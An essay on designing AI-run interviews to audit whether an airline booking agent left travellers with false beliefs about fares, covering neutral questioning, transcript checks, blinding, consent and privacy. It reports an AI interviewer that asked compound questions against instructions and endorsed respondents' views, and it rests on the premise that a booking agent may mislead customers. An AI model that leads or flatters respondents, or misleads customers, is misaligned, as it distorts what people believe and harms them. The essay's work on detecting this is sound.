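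Recording the first answer before any probe takes almost no extra effort. The evidence that it helps is indirect and comes mainly from experiments, such as one by researchers at Ohio State and Houston, in which people changed their answers after explaining them. Barari and colleagues give a separate practical reason, having found that too many probes early in a survey can make people drop out. They recommend placing probes in the middle or at the end. If the first answer comes before the probes, a traveller who quits during them has already given the most important answer. The ordinary software around the model should store that answer so that the model can't revise it in light of later ones. Some first answers will be too vague to classify ("I'd be covered"), and the auditor has to count these separately.

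### Telling the interviewer to be neutral

Instructions are the easiest remedy, but models don't follow them reliably. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* describes a voice interviewer, based on a 2025 version of GPT-4o, that was told to ask one question at a time. It still asked two or more in 66 of the 230 turns that contained a question (28.7%), and participants often answered only the first part. Answering only the second part would also be a problem. In a belief audit, a traveller might answer "What happens if you cancel, and did the agent explain that?" with "Yes, it did", and the auditor wouldn't learn what the traveller believes about the refund.

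The same interviewer also endorsed what people said. When one student described how companies might use AI to train staff, it replied that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes". The researchers distinguish this from praising the effort put into an answer, which can encourage people to say more without suggesting what to think. The distinction is useful in a belief audit, where "Thanks, that's a clear explanation" is fairly safe as long as the interviewer says it regardless of what the traveller expects.

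This result came from one model with a simple prompt, and newer models may follow the rule better. But the researchers suspect that a longer prompt wouldn't be enough, and propose checking every question against the rules before the interviewer asks it. For example, a second model could block any question that mentions a refund before the traveller does. This would add delay, and long pauses had already left some participants wondering whether the bot was still there, so the researchers suggest running the check while the participant is talking. A few extra seconds matter less in a typed interview.

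### Checking the transcripts

Someone has to find any leading questions that still get through. Ivey and colleagues had three people with experience in qualitative research look for leading questions in 100 interview excerpts, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro do the same. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the people agreed with one another at 0.68, and the model agreed with their median judgment at 0.70. A model can therefore do most of this checking about as well as a person, though people don't fully agree on what counts as leading.

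People should still read a random sample of transcripts that is large enough to catch rare problems. If one interview in 100 contains a leading question about refunds, someone who reads 30 transcripts has a 26% chance of finding at least one such question, and someone who reads 300 has a 95% chance.

The auditor can also look for problems before any traveller takes part. Ivey and colleagues ran the same five interviewers on simulated respondents and compared the results with the real interviews. Across the 15 combinations of interviewer and topic, the number of leading questions in the simulated interviews had a correlation of 0.98 with the number in the real ones. The correlation was still 0.93 when a very small model played the respondents. This is good evidence that an auditor can use simulations to choose the less leading of two prompts.

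The simulated respondents' reactions to leading questions aren't evidence of how people react, because they partly reflect the researchers' instructions, which told respondents with a poor memory to accept details that a question took for granted. When a question made simulated respondents uncomfortable, they tended to say so, and the interviewer moved on. Real people often said nothing to the interviewer and reported the question afterwards, so an interviewer that stops pressing in a simulation may not stop with a real traveller.

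A model that classifies the travellers' answers also needs checking, because it may pick up clues from the interviewer's questions. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) trained some models on only the interviewer's words from clinical interviews and others on only the participant's. On one of the datasets, the interviewer-only models did as well as the participant-only models or better, which the researchers attribute to the structure of the interviews. In a belief audit, if the interviewer asks "What makes you think so?" mainly after wrong answers, a classifier could flag travellers because they were asked that question. Hiding the interviewer's words prevents this, but then the classifier can't interpret a reply such as "Yes". If the main questions are fixed, the classifier can see them, because every traveller gets the same ones.

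### An interviewer that doesn't know who used the agent

A belief audit can keep the interviewer from knowing who used the agent, just as medical trials often keep doctors from knowing which patients got the real drug. The experts who rated the *SparkMe* transcripts didn't know which system had conducted each interview, but that guards only the ratings against bias. Evidence on AI interviewers that don't know who used the agent seems to be lacking.

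Blinding rules out questions about the agent's messages, and it may fail if travellers mention the agent. The auditor can test this by giving a model each transcript up to where the first answer is recorded and having it guess whether the traveller used the agent. If the two groups are the same size and the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding probably worked up to that point.

None of these precautions removes the uncertainty that comes from using a single interviewer. Dividing the interviews among four models would halve the 5-point standard error in the earlier example if the models' biases were unrelated, but models share many errors, so the reduction would be smaller.

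### What the auditor owes the traveller

Travellers should know before they agree to an interview that an AI will conduct it, as the respondents in Wuttke and colleagues' German study did. Explaining the purpose is harder, because "We want to find out whether our booking agent misled you" would put them on their guard.

One solution is to explain part of the purpose afterwards. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026), participants gave their consent and then judged a colleague's follow-up questions without knowing that a language model had written them. The researchers then told them and asked for their views again. An auditor could similarly say the interview is about the booking, explain the rest at the end, and then let travellers withdraw their answers. If the travellers who withdraw are mostly those who feel foolish about a mistake, the audit will miss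 some of the false beliefs it was meant to find.

The introduction should also say what the interview will not be used for. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, several participants brought up job interviews unprompted when they talked about AI interviewers. A traveller might similarly assume that their answers could affect a refund claim.

People also need a way to object during the interview. Ivey and colleagues gave participants a button that told the interviewer to change the subject and sent the exchange to the researchers. Uncomfortable people often didn't complain to the interviewer, so a button is probably better than relying on the interviewer to notice their discomfort.

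Privacy is harder to protect in a belief audit than in most surveys, because the auditor has to link each interview to the traveller's conversation with the agent. In a help page about its interviewer, Anthropic says that it stores interviews for up to five years and uses the answers to improve its models, and that staff who review interviews directly don't see the user's ID. For a belief audit, an outside organisation could keep the list that links interviews to bookings and delete it after the analysis. Wuttke and colleagues stored transcripts of the spoken interviews but no audio, which protects respondents better but makes it impossible to check for transcription errors.

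Finally, the auditor has to decide whether to correct false beliefs. If the auditor knows that a traveller wrongly expects a refund and says nothing, the traveller may lose money. But telling the traveller about the credit prevents the auditor from observing how long the false belief would have lasted or whether the traveller would have asked for a refund after cancelling.

The safest rule is probably to show every traveller the same short statement of the fare conditions at the end of the interview, whatever they answered. If the interviewer corrected only the people it flagged, it would miss some who need the correction and wrongly tell others that they had misunderstood. A standard statement also doesn't imply that the agent did anything wrong. Travellers should see it while they can still exchange the ticket, which may mean interviewing them within a day or two of booking.

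To find out how long false beliefs last, the auditor can interview one random group the day after booking and a different group a month later, so that each person answers only once and gets the statement straight afterwards. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because once the first group's answers show that many customers expect money they won't get, the airline ought to tell all of them, including those whose interviews are still a month away.
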